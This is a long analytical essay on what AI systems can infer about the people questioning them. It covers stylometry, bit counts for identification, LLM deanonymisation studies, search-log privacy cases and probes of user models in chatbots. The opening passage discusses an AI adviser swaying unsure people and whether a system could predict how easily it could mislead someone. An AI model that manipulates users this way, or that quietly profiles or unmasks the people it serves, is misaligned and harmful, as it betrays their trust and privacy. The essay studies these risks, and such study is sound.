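Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at the start, but they were no harder to persuade. Recognising a beginner from their vocabulary may therefore do little to help a system predict how easily it could mislead them. Their confidence about the particular point would be a better guide, which Jones and colleagues measured by asking participants to move a slider. No one has tested whether a system could estimate that confidence as well from the wording of a question.

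Most participants also had trouble judging the adviser. When nobody told them the right answers, they trusted an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row as much as one that had been right four times. In the final conversations without such feedback, the adviser changed people's minds 89% of the time when they had been unsure and 44% of the time when they had been confident.

An oracle may not need to detect this vulnerability, because people mostly ask about things they are unsure of and often can't check the answer. But the participants were discussing puzzles with nothing at stake, whereas someone who asks about their own heart medicine has more reason to check the reply with a pharmacist before believing it.

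## Identifying the individual from style and incidental detail

A system might correctly infer that someone asking about a child's fever is a mother who lives in Melbourne and works in a hospital, and still have thousands of women to choose between. To identify the one who wrote the question, which researchers call deanonymisation, the system needs either enough incidental detail to rule out everyone else or a recognisable writing style. Scholars used stylometry, the measurement of writing style, for this purpose long before language models existed.

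### Measuring style by counting common words

Stylometry traditionally relies on function words such as "the", "and" and "but". People use these words whatever they are writing about and rarely think about how often they do, so the frequencies depend more on the writer than on the subject. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows published a simple method for comparing these frequencies, called Delta.

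The method starts with a collection of texts by many writers. We list the most common words in it, usually a hundred or more, and work out how often each one occurs in each text. We then standardise the frequencies, because some words vary much more between writers than others. For each word, we subtract the group's average from the text's frequency and divide by the group's standard deviation, which gives a z-score. Delta is the average difference between two texts' z-scores, ignoring the signs:

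Delta(A, B) = (|z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)|) / n

where n is the number of words on the list. The best guess is the candidate whose known writing has the lowest Delta from the unsigned text.

The next table gives an invented example with three words. The figures are occurrences per 100 words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Group average | Standard deviation | Unsigned text | Writer A | Writer B |
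|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 (+1.0) | 5.0 (0.0) | 6.0 (+1.0) |
| and | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 (−1.0) | 2.6 (−0.8) | 2.75 (−0.5) |
| but | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 (+1.0) | 0.8 (+1.0) | 0.4 (−1.0) |

Writer A's z-scores differ from those of the unsigned text by 1.0, 0.2 and 0, so Delta is 0.4. Writer B's differ by 0, 0.5 and 2.0, so Delta is 0.83, and A is the better match. Adding up the raw differences would have favoured B (0.65 against 1.1). Standardising changes the answer because writers vary a lot in how often they use "the", while B's rate for "but" is unusually far from the unsigned text's. One candidate always has the lowest Delta, so the method produces a name even if the real author isn't on the list.

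Delta needs long texts. If "but" makes up 0.6% of someone's writing, its share in a sample of n words varies by chance with a standard deviation of roughly √(0.006/n). In 6,000 words that is 0.1 percentage points, half the spread between writers in the example. In a 40-word question it is 1.2 points, six times the spread. Whoever wrote it, a question of that length would have a z-score for "but" of −3 if the word didn't appear and +9.5 if it appeared once.

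### From two candidates to 100,000

In the most famous early study, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace (1964) had long texts and only two candidate authors. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both wrote essays for *The Federalist*, a series urging Americans to adopt the Constitution, and historians disagreed about which of them wrote 12 of the essays. In their known writing, Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words and Madison about 0.2 times.

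Suppose a disputed essay of 2,000 words never uses "upon". At their usual rates, Hamilton would use it about six times in an essay of that length and Madison 0.4 times. If each use were independent of the others, the chance of finding none would be e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, for Hamilton and e⁻⁰·⁴, or 67%, for Madison. The word's absence would therefore be about 270 times as likely if Madison wrote the essay. Words cluster more than this model allows, so Mosteller and Wallace used a more cautious one, but combining many such words still gave them strong evidence that Madison wrote all 12 disputed essays.

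In the 2012 paper *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification*, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tested a program that matched unsigned blog posts to one of 100,000 blogs. It picked the right blog more than 20% of the time, compared with a 1 in 100,000 chance for a random guess. When they let it skip uncertain cases, more than 80% of its answers were right, but it identified about half as many authors. However, the program compared posts with others from the same blog, and a blogger may write quite differently when asking a chatbot for help.

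### How many bits a name takes

Information theory puts these problems on a common scale. One bit of information halves the number of candidates, so singling out one of N people takes log₂ N bits. Choosing between Hamilton and Madison takes 1 bit, identifying one of 100,000 bloggers takes 16.6, and identifying one of the 8.2 billion people alive takes about 33. An oracle whose questioners are 50 known staff members needs only 5.6 bits to tell which of them is asking.

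A clue that fits a fraction p of the candidates provides log₂(1/p) bits of information about who the person is. The same clue can therefore provide more information in one group than in another.

| What the text reveals | Among everyone alive | Among 50 staff in Melbourne |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Melbourne (about 5 million people) | 10.7 bits | 0 bits |
| Is a woman (about half of all people; 20 of the staff) | 1 bit | 1.3 bits |
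| Speaks Polish (about 40 million people; 2 of the staff) | 7.7 bits | 4.6 bits |

If the clues are independent, their bits add up. Worldwide, the three clues total 19.4 bits and leave about 12,000 people. In the office, the last two total 6 bits, which is enough on average to leave one person or none. But clues often overlap. For example, a question about a Myki card adds little information once the system has inferred that the person asking lives in Melbourne.

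A few details that seem harmless can together identify a person. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, date of birth and gender single out 87% of Americans. The country had about 29,000 postcodes, so knowing someone's postcode gives almost 15 bits of information if people are spread evenly among them. A date of birth gives about the same, and gender adds one more bit. The total is nearly 31 bits, and 28 are enough to single out one of 250 million people.

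Having just enough bits leaves a guess uncertain, because most clues are matters of likelihood. Roughly,

odds that the guess is right = 2^(bits of evidence − bits needed)

Suppose a message's style is 200 times as likely to come from one particular person as from anyone else. That is 7.6 bits of evidence. If the writer is one of 50 staff, 5.6 bits are enough for even odds, and the other 2 raise the odds to about 4 to 1, so the guess has an 80% chance of being right. If the writer is one of 10 million people, the odds are only about 1 to 50,000. Being 99% sure takes 6.6 bits more than even odds, for a total of about 12 bits for the staff and 40 for everyone alive.

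An oracle with few questioners has a much easier problem than an investigator searching the internet. It still needs something to link the text to, such as a staff list, samples of each person's writing or facts about them in its training data. Without something like this, it might be able to tell questioners apart, but it couldn't name them.

### Searching the web for a writer

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well a language model can identify a person when it can search the web. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so that the researchers could check the answers. A model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers had names, account handles and other direct identifiers removed. They then gave the summary to an agent, a model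 that can run its own searches, and asked it who the person was.

The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest, so its precision was 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, it correctly identified 25% to 52%, with a precision of 72% to 90%.

The researchers also tried the agent on people whose identities were hidden. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews in which an AI asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their work. Of the 33 who discussed their past research, the agent appears to have identified nine. For two others it named someone who did not fit the transcript, and for the remaining 22 it gave no name. The researchers had to judge the matches themselves, so the counts are uncertain. This test most resembles questioning an oracle, because the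 scientists were talking to an AI. But they were answering questions about their own projects, and an unusual project can be easy to match to a published paper.

The 67% comes from a group that is unusually easy to identify. As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who link an account to their real name probably care less about anonymity than most users and reveal more in their posts. The researchers argue that an attacker should make no more wrong guesses about other people, so its guesses are likely to be right in other settings too. This doesn't follow, because precision also depends on the number of right guesses. If the agent made the same 25 mistakes but correctly identified only a tenth as many people, about 23, its precision would fall from 90% to 48%.

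### Matching profiles in a fixed pool

Web searches are hard to study because nobody knows exactly how many candidates the agent considered. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a system that compares a profile with a fixed pool of candidates. Language models extract details that might identify someone, a search program finds the most similar candidates, and a stronger model chooses among them and estimates its confidence. The researchers described the method in general terms and withheld their code and data to make misuse harder.

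They compared it with an older technique, adapted from a study that linked anonymous Netflix film ratings to public reviews. The next table shows the share of people each method found (its recall) when 99% of its answers had to be right.

| Task | Candidates | Older technique | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's film comments in one forum to their comments in others | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |

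The second task was harder, even though the pool was smaller, because the system could use only people's opinions of films. About half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. When the researchers lowered the required precision to 90%, the system found 3.1% of the users with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. The amount a person had revealed mattered far more than the size of the pool.

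On the LinkedIn task, again at 90% precision, recall fell gradually as the pool grew, from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Identifying someone in the larger pool requires about 6.5 more bits of information, so recall fell by about two percentage points per extra bit. Extrapolating to 100 million candidates gives 27% recall, but that pool is more than a thousand times larger than any tested.

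A real search may also have no right answer, because the person isn't in the pool. In a third task, which matched Reddit users' older comments to newer ones, Lermen and colleagues included 5,000 people without a match. They calculated that even if only one search in 10,000 had a right answer, a system could still find 9% of the people who did have a match, at 90% precision. That estimate is fragile because it depends on the system having made no false matches among the 5,000. A single one would have lowered the estimated precision to about 4%. To reach 90%, the system could make only about one false match in a million searches, and 5,000 searches are far too few to establish a rate that low.

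The result at 99% precision on the LinkedIn task is more robust. At that precision, the system made about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones. If only a tenth as many people were identifiable and the system made the same number of mistakes, about 90% of its matches would still be correct.

### Recognising a writer from training data

An oracle that can't search the web can name only people it encountered in training, unless someone gives it a list. This seemed a tight restriction until recently, because studies in 2025 found that language models could recognise famous authors but struggled with others. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a single text and asked who wrote it, without giving them web access, a list of candidates or samples of writing.

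Their largest test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the names of the 3,342 reviewers, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer 55% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, was right 49% of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%.

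Reviewers are nearly ideal targets for identification because they are researchers with published papers, writing about their own specialities. Once a model recognises a text as a review for this conference, only a few thousand people could plausibly have written it (11.7 bits), and the topic rules out most of them.

Results for other writers depended heavily on how much they had published. The Reddit figures in the next table count a person's posts and comments in the same forum over the past year, and the story figures count readers' ratings on the book site Goodreads.

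| Writer | Texts for which Fable 5.2 named the author |
|---|---|
| Reddit user, more than 500 posts | 69% |
| Reddit user, 1 to 50 posts | 13% |
| Reddit user, no posts | 2% |
| Story writer, more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |
| Story writer, 1,000 to 10,000 ratings | 50% |
| Story writer, no Goodreads profile | 4% |

For Reddit users, the right answer was a username, which may not lead to a real person. Desai and colleagues also asked the models, in separate conversations, how familiar they were with each name. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated very familiar and none by people it rated unknown. Most people who use a chatbot have published very little, so they are closer to the bottom rows of the table than the top.

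Fable 5.2 also identified writers more often from longer stories, naming the writer of 4 of 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of 30 over 4,000 words. Its stated confidence helped indicate which answers were right. On texts from public sources, it reported at least 25% confidence for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. A system that acts only on its most confident guesses could therefore leave most people unnamed and still be right about most of those it names.

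A model may have information about a writer that prompting fails to reveal, so tests like these give only a lower limit on what it knows, as the essayist Gwern points out in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*. The Reddit results support this. When Fable 5.2 reasoned for longer before answering, its accuracy on accounts it rated as slightly familiar rose from 8% to 38%, although there were only 19 such accounts.

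### Style and subject

A model that names an author may have recognised the writing style, or it may have inferred who was likely to write about the subject. Lermen's system relied mainly on what people said. Traditional stylometry tries to exclude subject matter, because a program that has only learned that one candidate writes about whales will fail to identify that person when they write about tax.

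Desai and colleagues tried to separate the two using 34 recent research papers. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords describing each paper and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named an author of the paper 12% of the time, and 53% of the time with the title and abstract. Given the full text and asked who had written it, Opus 5.5 named an author 76% of the time.

The full text contains methods, references and examples as well as style. Among reviews from open-review journals, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who had cited their own work, compared with 17% of those who hadn't. Having a model reword texts to disguise their style reduced Opus 5.5's accuracy on private peer reviews from about 41% to 15%, but on papers only from 35% to 31%. Subject matter seems to be enough to identify who wrote many of the papers, while identifying reviewers seems to depend more on wording.

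In other cases, several clues combine to identify someone. One reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* mentioned being "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and discussed whether economic growth makes people happier in the long run. Fable 5.2 correctly guessed who the reviewer was. It explained that these details left a few specialists, and that British spelling and slightly non-native phrasing ruled out most of them.

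Such explanations may not describe how the model reached its answer. Desai and colleagues had another model check a sample of the factual claims in the models' explanations, and most were accurate, but a model could still have added a true statement about a reviewer after settling on a name.

### Unpublished drafts

Writers had already begun noticing this ability in the spring of 2026. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper described how Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. With a fantasy novel, it needed about 500 words. She had turned off the memory feature, and a friend who ran the tests on his own computer got the same result.

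Other people repeated the experiment. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude recognised from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel and from a shorter excerpt of a eulogy for her mother. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), the experiment also worked for the journalist Tom Chivers, who used a passage from his 2019 book. That is weaker evidence, because the book may have been in the training data.

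Stevens (2026) is a much less well-known writer, who calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities in *Claude knows who you are*. Claude denied knowing who he was when he asked, but it identified him from several of his texts. One was a set of instructions telling Claude how to behave, from which he had removed his location and some of his most distinctive preferences. This is the most relevant case for an answering system, because instructions to a chatbot are much more like questions than a newspaper column is.

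ChatGPT, however, attributed Piper's column to the journalist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini attributed it to the blogger Scott Alexander. Claude could not name friends of hers who had published little under their own names. When she gave it one friend's messages from a private chat group, it guessed Piper and another member of the group, both close friends of the writer. Piper suggests that people pick up habits of style from their social circle. If so, a system could correctly infer someone's circle but confidently name the wrong member.

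A reader who commented on Piper's article offered a different explanation for some of her results. Few people ask chatbots to guess the author of a passage, and Piper had done it often. If records of those tests were in the training data, the request alone would make the model more likely to name her, regardless of the passage. This explanation is reasonable, and it would also account for why her name came up for a friend's messages. It can't explain the ICML results, where the same request accompanied thousands of reviews by different people.

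### Naming someone from a question

Piper concluded that Claude can tell who she is "within a few exchanges of any substance". Her tests, however, gave it passages of prose and explicitly asked it to name the author. Nobody seems to have measured how often a model can name people from ordinary questions, which are shorter and contain less of the writer's own reasoning. A question like "Can I freeze cooked rice?" gives a system almost nothing to recognise, even if the person asking has published a lot of writing.

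Questioners would be easier to identify under the original idea of an oracle. They would probably include AI researchers, many of whom publish papers and argue online, which makes them more like the ICML reviewers than the public. There would also be few questioners. If the system has a list of all 50 staff and their duties, and two of them look after the cooling pumps, then the question "Why is pump 3 vibrating?" provides up to 4.6 of the 5.6 bits needed to identify the person asking, without any evidence from style.

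A preference for "whilst" over "while" could show which of the two people is asking, if the system has a sample of each person's writing. Someone who joined after the training data was collected would not be in the system's memory, however much they had published since. The staff list could also mislead the system, because the person asking about the pump may be a colleague covering the night shift.

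## How much a series of questions can reveal, and where the limit lies

Someone who uses an oracle at work may send it several questions a day for years. Most questions reveal little about the person, but a system that remembers them can combine what it learns from each. How much it learns about the person depends on whether later questions add new evidence or repeat what earlier ones showed.

### Averaging many weak estimates

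In the chatbot experiment by Peters and colleagues, GPT-4's personality ratings had a mean correlation of only .117 with questionnaire scores when people had sent 15 messages to a plain assistant. Suppose a system rates the same person after each of k such sessions and then averages the ratings. Let r₁ be the correlation between one session's rating and the questionnaire, and let ρ be the correlation between the ratings from any two sessions. The correlation for the average is

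rₖ = r₁·√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

To derive this, we measure all the scores in standard deviations. The covariance between the average rating and the questionnaire is still r₁, because each session's rating has that same covariance with the questionnaire. The variance of the average is (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, which falls as k grows because some of the errors cancel. Dividing r₁ by the square root of that variance gives the formula.

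If ρ is .2, ten sessions raise the correlation from .117 to .22. With more sessions it approaches but never exceeds r₁/√ρ, which is .26. The chance of correctly ranking two people picked at random rises from 54% to 57% after ten sessions and stays below 59% however many sessions there are.

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for ordinary conversations with an assistant, and the result depends heavily on it.

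| Assumed ρ | Correlation after ten sessions | Limit with unlimited sessions |
|---|---|---|
| .014 | .35 | 1.00 |
| .05 | .31 | .52 |
| .2 | .22 | .26 |
| .5 | .16 | .17 |

The value in the first row is r₁ squared, which is what ρ would be if two ratings of the same person had only the trait in common. The errors would then be unrelated, and averaging enough sessions would cancel them almost completely. When ρ is .2, most of the agreement between sessions comes from something other than the trait. For example, a person might write curtly because they always type on a phone. A system that mistook this for disagreeableness would make the same mistake however many sessions it averaged.

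The formula also holds only if all sessions are equally informative and the system simply averages them. One question about whether to attend a cousin's wedding may reveal more than 50 about converting units, and a good reader would give it more weight. A system that compared all the sessions could also find patterns that no single session shows, such as a person who always asks for a packing list two weeks before a trip. The limit of .26 therefore applies only to simple averaging, and a system that made better use of the same sessions could exceed it.

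Evidence about a fact such as the asker's home town accumulates differently, because one clue can settle it. If one question in 50 reveals the town, and the questions are independent, the chance that at least one of n questions reveals it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 18% after ten questions, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100.

### What longer chat histories have added

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research in which users revealed more of their personal attributes over repeated interactions. Zaman and Garimella measured how quickly this happens in real ChatGPT histories. Their model predicted each user's attributes from the first 5% of the messages, then the first 10%, and so on up to the whole history. The next table gives the share of users for whom it was right.

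| Share of history read | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always giving the most common answer) | 43% | 66% | 40% |
| 5% | 59% | 73% | 43% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 49% |
| 50% | 78% | 76% | 52% |
| 100% | 81% | 76% | 52% |

Users had sent about 1,000 messages each on average, so the first 5% of a history was typically dozens of messages. Those messages provided about two-thirds of what the model learned about gender from the full history. The second half of the history added almost nothing on gender or age.

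People revealed personal things almost as often in the second half of their histories as in the first, which on average contained 52% of the messages that disclosed something personal. The additional messages helped the model little, partly because it kept making the same mistakes. It treated technical subjects as a sign that the user was a man, so a woman who asks about Linux every week keeps giving it misleading evidence. The model recognised 46% of the women from a quarter of their messages and only 50% from all of them.

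### What search logs revealed

Search queries resemble questions put to an oracle more closely than forum posts do, and researchers have studied them for much longer. In 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' searches, replacing each account name with a number. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006) puts the total at 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts over three months, or about 32 per account.

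Reporters soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. Schneier (2006), in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, quotes the searches that led to her. She had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in a particular local subdivision. Thousands of people could have typed any one of these searches, but AOL had given all of hers the same number, so the reporters could look for someone who fitted them all.

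The same searches would have given a false picture of her health. She told the New York Times (*A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, 2006) that she often looked up medical conditions for her friends, and that she had searched for nicotine because a friend needed to quit smoking. A system could have identified her correctly and still wrongly concluded that she smoked. The case shows that identification was possible, but not how often it would succeed. AOL's spokesman said he knew of no other user who had been identified from the data.

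Later studies looked for broader patterns. *Privacy in Targeted Advertising* (2020) describes a model, trained on Facebook users' "likes", that predicted people's age, gender, religion and political views from their queries. *Demographic differences in search engine use with implications for cohort selection* (2018) found that women and younger people tended to type longer queries, while income made no significant difference. Even a real difference between averages can reveal very little about one person's search.

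Zaman and Garimella could compare searches and chats directly because 212 of their Indian users had also donated their Google and YouTube histories. The model identified gender correctly for 91% of these users from their Google searches and for 89% from their ChatGPT messages, while always answering "man" would have been right for 82%. It inferred religion better from YouTube searches than from chats (a weighted F1 of .83 against .71), but age better from chats than from Google searches (.54 against .44). Search queries contain no pasted letters or drafts, so a long enough record of short queries can evidently reveal such attributes.

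Some chatbot logs are more intimate than search logs. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users did not have to create an account or enter personal details. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from a single conversation. But people talking about their mental health have reasons to describe their lives that most questioners lack.

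### Wiping the memory, and sharing a channel

The number that AOL attached to each account worked like a memory because it linked one person's questions. Without such a link, a system has to treat each question as if it came from a new person.

In July 2026 the European Commission set rules for how Alphabet, Google's parent company, must anonymise search data before sharing it with rivals. At most three closely related queries may stay together, and no common label connects the rest of a person's history. The rules also remove exact times and any query containing a name or other specific term that 50 or fewer signed-in users had searched for.

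d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, tried to find particular people in a sample of this data. They built profiles of 98,501 people from public sources, using events such as conferences and sports competitions to work out what those people might have searched for and when. Google confirmed correct matches for 0.094% of them, or about 93 people, at an average of three hours' work for each. The removal of rare terms probably contributed to the low rate, so splitting up the histories can't take all the credit.

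The Commission also tested whether a language model could link separated queries from the same person. In groups of 1,000 queries, its accuracy was as low as 10% for moderately similar queries and close to random guessing for dissimilar ones. A question about a tax form and a later one about a rash contain little to show that the same person asked both. It would be much easier to work out which of a handful of colleagues asked each query, especially if they had different jobs.

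When several people use the same channel, a system that remembers everything may combine them into one profile. Suppose m people with unrelated personalities contribute equally, and the system averages all their sessions. Each person's share of the average is 1/m, but the standard deviation of the average falls only by a factor of √m. The average's correlation with any one person's score is therefore the correlation from that person's own sessions divided by √m.

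The next table shows the correlation between the system's final rating and the score of the person it is answering under four arrangements. Each person holds ten sessions, and r₁ is .117 and ρ is .2, as before.

| | One questioner | Four questioners, treated as one |
|---|---|---|
| Memory kept | .22 | .11 |
| Memory wiped after each session | .12 | .12 |

With four people on the channel, a system that naively pooled their sessions would do slightly worse than one that retained nothing, because three-quarters of its evidence would be about other people. If it could tell the four apart by their style or subjects, it would get back to .22 for each. Pooling does less harm to inferences about facts the group shares. Four members of a household all provide evidence about the city they live in, but a system could easily attribute one member's illness to another.

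Wiping the memory after every question would lower the figure below .12, since .12 comes from 15 messages. If the messages in a session also correlate at .2, running the formula backwards gives about .06 for a single message. The single-message figure would be higher if they correlate more strongly.

Commercial chatbots increasingly keep a memory. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) cites audits of ChatGPT's memory that found inferred attributes stored alongside personal details. A stored inference, even a mistaken one, can outlast the conversation that prompted it. If a system has recorded that someone is a beginner and interprets their later questions on that assumption, its successive estimates will agree more (a higher ρ) without becoming more accurate.

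### Why no reader can get more than the text contains

A better reader can make better use of the same questions, but only up to a limit. Information theory expresses this limit in the data-processing inequality. Let X be something about the person, such as how extraverted they are, Y the text they typed, and Z the estimate that a reader makes from the text. If the person affects the estimate only through the text, then

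I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that no processing of the text can add information about the person that the text didn't already contain.

Suppose 1,000 people type "How do I convert cups to grams?" and 520 of them are more extraverted than average. A system that sees only those words has no basis for rating them differently. Its best strategy is to guess "more extraverted" every time, which is right 52% of the time. Even a superintelligent system could do no better without other information.

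Background knowledge can be such a source. The phrase "hook turn" narrows down a writer's location only for a reader who knows where drivers make hook turns. A staff list provides information about the questioners before they type anything. To include such knowledge, we replace Y with the text and the reader's background knowledge together. In the chatbot experiment, drawing people out raised the mean correlation to .443. This is consistent with the inequality because drawing people out changes what they type.

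If ratings and questionnaire scores are normally distributed, the information that one gives about the other is

I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

A correlation of .117 corresponds to about 0.01 bits and one of .443 to about 0.16 bits. By the inequality, the transcripts must contain at least this much information about the questionnaire scores, so any measured accuracy gives a lower bound on what the text reveals. Nobody can calculate the upper limit directly, because that would require knowing how likely each kind of person is to write each possible text.

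### Are present results close to the limit?

The weak results for personality may mean that ordinary questions contain little more information than current systems already find, so accuracy is close to its limit. Alternatively, current systems may be missing information that better ones will find in the same words.

The best evidence for a limit comes from comparing what the same model can infer from different texts. GPT-4 rated people's personalities far more accurately when the chatbot had encouraged them to talk about themselves than in plain conversations. The University of Michigan reports that AI ratings based on video diaries and recordings of people's thoughts were very similar to people's ratings of themselves. Both results suggest that ordinary requests provide weak evidence of personality, but neither rules out that GPT-4 missed fainter signs in the plain conversations.

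The older results clearly understated how often people can be identified. Language models raised recall from 0.1% to 45% in matching accounts to LinkedIn profiles, even though the people had written nothing new. Better models also improved the inference of basic attributes, though by less. Before their main study, Zaman and Garimella compared four open models with between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Accuracy rose from 68% to 83% on country, 62% to 76% on gender and 38% to 51% on age between the smallest and largest models. Each figure rests on only 100 predictions, so the gaps between neighbouring models could be chance, but accuracy rose at every step for all three attributes. The largest of the four is now well behind the best systems.

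Some models also do worse when they have more to read, which an ideal reader would not do on average, because it could ignore the extra text. Zaman and Garimella's model identified the right age bracket for 52% of users from the first 60% of their messages, 43% from the first 65%, and 53% from the first 70%. The extra messages can't have removed the information in the earlier ones, so the model must have been well below the limit at the 65% mark. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Personality Assessment from Human-Agent Dialogues*, likewise found that fewer rounds of conversation usually gave better personality assessments.

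A model that matches careful human judges hasn't necessarily found everything there is to find. Tech.co's *AI Chatbots Already Know Everything About You, Like It or Not* quotes Mislav Balunović, one of the researchers behind the Reddit profiles, as saying that the best models are "almost as accurate as humans". But that comparison relies on labels people assigned, so it can't show whether a model noticed something they had missed. Human performance isn't the upper limit either, since classifiers found a weak signal of openness to persuasion in the ChangeMyView posts where human judges found none.

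The comparison with friends doesn't settle the question either. GPT-4 did about as well as friends in the study by Peters and Matz, but friends know far more about a person than what they post on Facebook, so this doesn't show that GPT-4 inferred everything the posts could reveal. A proper test would have people read the plain-assistant transcripts and rate the writers, and nobody seems to have published one.

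Questionnaire error can't explain the low scores either. With the reliabilities assumed earlier (.85 and .6), a perfect judge of personality would reach a correlation of .92 in the chatbot experiment and .77 in the interviews that Zhu and colleagues studied. The models scored far below both. This doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the text and how much from the model reading it.

Interview studies give some reason to suspect that the limit lies in the model reading the answers. Matšenas and colleagues cite a model trained on more than three million job-interview transcripts, which predicted personality with an average correlation of .37. Zhu and colleagues used general models without such training. The interviews and personality measures also differed, so training may explain only part of the gap in results.

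On present evidence, the results for location and identity show the least that a system could infer, while those for personality from ordinary requests are probably closer to the most it could infer. The second judgment is much less certain, because it relies on a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and on the small 2019 model that Cögendez and colleagues trained. The most direct check would be to give the 2024 transcripts to a series of stronger models. If their scores levelled off near .12, the limit would probably be the text itself, but a rise to .25 would show that GPT-4 had missed most of the information about personality in the transcripts.

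## What a language model represents about its user without being asked

In nearly all the experiments so far, someone asked a model to infer something about the writer, such as their age, neuroticism or name. A person who asks an oracle about a tax form doesn't request this, but the system might still form a user model, meaning a representation of the person it is answering. The user model might change the answer even if the system never mentions it.

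Suppose someone mentions a Myki card, which is used on Melbourne's public transport, and later asks how to find a good dentist. Their text contains information about where they live, whatever the system does with it. The system represents them as living in Melbourne if something inside it stands for that location, and the same thing would do so if the clue had been a hook turn or a postcode. It uses that representation if the representation causes it to recommend dentists in Melbourne. Researchers can show that the text contains the information without showing that the system represents it, and they can find a representation that doesn't affect the answer.

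### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, has 24 layers, and each list contains 2,880 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about the input from one of these lists. For an attribute with two values, the probe can be a logistic regression, as in older author profiling, but with weights on activations instead of word counts.

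To train a probe for gender, researchers run the model on conversations with users whose gender they know, record the activations, and choose the probe weights that best separate women from men. They then test the probe on conversations it hasn't seen. This process doesn't change the language model.

Researchers can also use the probe's weights to alter the model's activations while it writes an answer, which they call steering. They add N times each weight to the corresponding activation, which raises the log odds that the probe computes by N(w₁² + … + wₙ²), where w₁ to wₙ are the weights. Because this change in the probe's reading is guaranteed, the experiment is informative only if the model's answer changes too.

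### What the words alone give away

In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues used probes to look for user models in several open chatbots. Their best-known results, from 2024, concern Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B. Real conversations with users of known background were scarce, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The probes correctly classified the attribute in over 90% of these conversations.

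In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tried the same task without a language model. Garg trained classifiers using only short sequences of words and letters from the conversations, and compared their accuracy with the published figures.

| Attribute (number of categories) | Probe, after an added sentence about the user | Probe, at the end of the user's message | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4) | .98 | .96 | .98 |
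| Gender (2) | .94 | .91 | .92 |
| Education (3) | .96 | .93 | .97 |
| Socioeconomic status (3) | .97 | .95 | .96 |

The added sentence has the form "I think the age of this user is", so it prompts the model for a fact about the user. Probing at the end of the user's own message is closer to ordinary use, and all four probes tested there did slightly worse than the classifier that used only words. With the added sentence, the probes and the classifier performed too similarly to tell which was better.

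The classifier did about as well with the user's messages alone, so the clues were in what the role-played users wrote. Some of those clues may have come from the writing style of the model playing the user. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's, accuracy fell to between .76 and .90, and Garg concludes that the classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's style. The results for age fit this conclusion, since a classifier trained on Llama 2's conversations scored .93 and the one trained on GPT-3.5's scored .88. For gender, the scores were .77 and .76, so accuracy may have been lower because Llama 2's conversations contained fewer clues to gender.

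Garg's comparison shows that the probes' accuracy is not evidence of a user model, but as Garg acknowledges, it doesn't show that the chatbot lacks one. By the data-processing inequality, the activations can't contain more information about the user than the text and the model's background knowledge do. If the words reveal the answer 98% of the time, a probe could score about .98 whether the model had an excellent idea of its user or its activations merely encoded the words.

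To measure what a probe adds, Garg divides its lead over the words by the room left for improvement:

(probe − words only) / (1 − words only)

This comes to .27 for gender and −.24 for education, calculated from unrounded scores. With only a few percentage points of room, small errors change these values a lot, and Garg does not interpret them.

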